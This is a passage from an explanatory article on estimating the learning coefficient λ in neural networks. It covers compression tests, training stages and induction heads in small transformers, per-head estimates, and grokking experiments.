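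The correlation may also partly reflect a shared trend. In most of the models, the estimated λ rises smoothly during training, and plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. An R² of 0.98 along one training run is therefore weaker evidence than it would be across independently trained models.

Other forms of compression gave mixed results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with low-rank approximations, models with a higher estimated λ mostly tolerated less compression, but the relationship levelled off late in the training of Pythia-6.9B. Adding noise in proportion to each weight's size gave the expected trend. Adding equal noise to every weight gave a more complicated pattern, probably because the weights changed in size during training. Removing random attention heads produced loss curves that were too uneven for a comparison.

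Together, these tests support using the estimates to rank checkpoints of one model by how precisely their weights must be specified, but not treating the estimates as accurate values of λ. If λ were 300, halving the tolerated rise in loss would require only about 300 more bits to specify all of Pythia-6.9B's weights, or one bit for every 23 million weights.

### The estimates change during training, but the symmetries don't

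A model's architecture fixes the dimension of its symmetry group. The two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues has 65,408 symmetry directions at every step of training, unless some weights become exactly degenerate. These directions lower the upper bound on λ by 32,704 at each checkpoint, so the reduction cancels when we compare checkpoints.

The estimated learning coefficient changes considerably during training. Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model. In the first 900 steps, the language model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences. It then developed attention heads that attend to the previous token and, by step 17,000, induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed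 it. The estimate fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and they suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds.

In the regression transformer, the estimated learning coefficient rose while the model learned to use the examples in its input, then fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000. During the fall, many of the layer normalisation gains shrank to zero, although training used no weight decay. By the end, the model read its prediction from only a few of the 64 coordinates of the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, because weights connected to the other coordinates stop affecting the prediction.

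Concentrating the readout on a few coordinates need not lower λ by itself. The model's prediction is a single number, so it always depends on one direction in the final residual stream. A rotation can align this direction with a coordinate axis without changing the function or λ. λ would fall only if weights elsewhere lost their effect. Hoogland and colleagues also note that their arguments require weights to become exactly zero, and that they haven't shown that rising degeneracy causes the changes in structure.

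The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, two simple measures of sharpness, revealed only one of the four stage boundaries in the regression transformer. They fell for part of training while the estimate of λ rose, and later rose while it fell. With nβ and γ both at 66.7, every direction with a curvature well above 1 adds almost 1/2 to the estimate, so a few very steep directions dominate the trace but not the estimate. The estimate therefore contains information that the two sharpness measures don't, but it could still change because many directions become slightly less curved, without any becoming exactly flat.

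### Attention heads with the same symmetries

Comparing heads within one model gives a cleaner test, because they all have the same architecture. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) sampled the weights of one head at a time, with the rest of the two-layer language model frozen. Each of the 16 heads has 32,768 weights and 2,048 symmetry directions of its own, so λ is at most 15,360 for every head.

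The heads' estimates were similar early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by how their estimates changed during training, and the groups matched what the heads did. Heads that followed simple rules, such as matching brackets or finding earlier occurrences of a token, ended training with lower estimates than heads that had memorised many short sequences. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that the values are accurate, but have reason to believe the order of the heads is correct.

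They then kept the weights fixed and switched the data from general text to computer code. The estimates rose for the induction heads and fell for the heads that had memorised sequences uncommon in code. Two induction heads with nearly identical estimates on general text had different estimates on code, and the one with the higher estimate mattered more for predicting punctuation and special characters. A symmetry of the architecture holds on any data, so it can't explain these changes. The new data must have altered either the exact degeneracy or the curvature, but we can't tell which from the estimates alone.

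Estimates also change during grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later generalises to new ones. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada estimated λ before and after the transition to try to predict how long grokking takes from the change in free energy, which combines the loss with λ̂. The relationship was in the expected direction but weak. In the toy model of superposition, even its direction depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

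A lower estimate of the learning coefficient also does not always indicate the solution that generalises. In a separate regression problem, Lakkapragada compared a wide ReLU network that had memorised the data with a linear model that had learned the underlying waves. The memorising network had the lower estimate, which Lakkapragada attributes to its many singularities.
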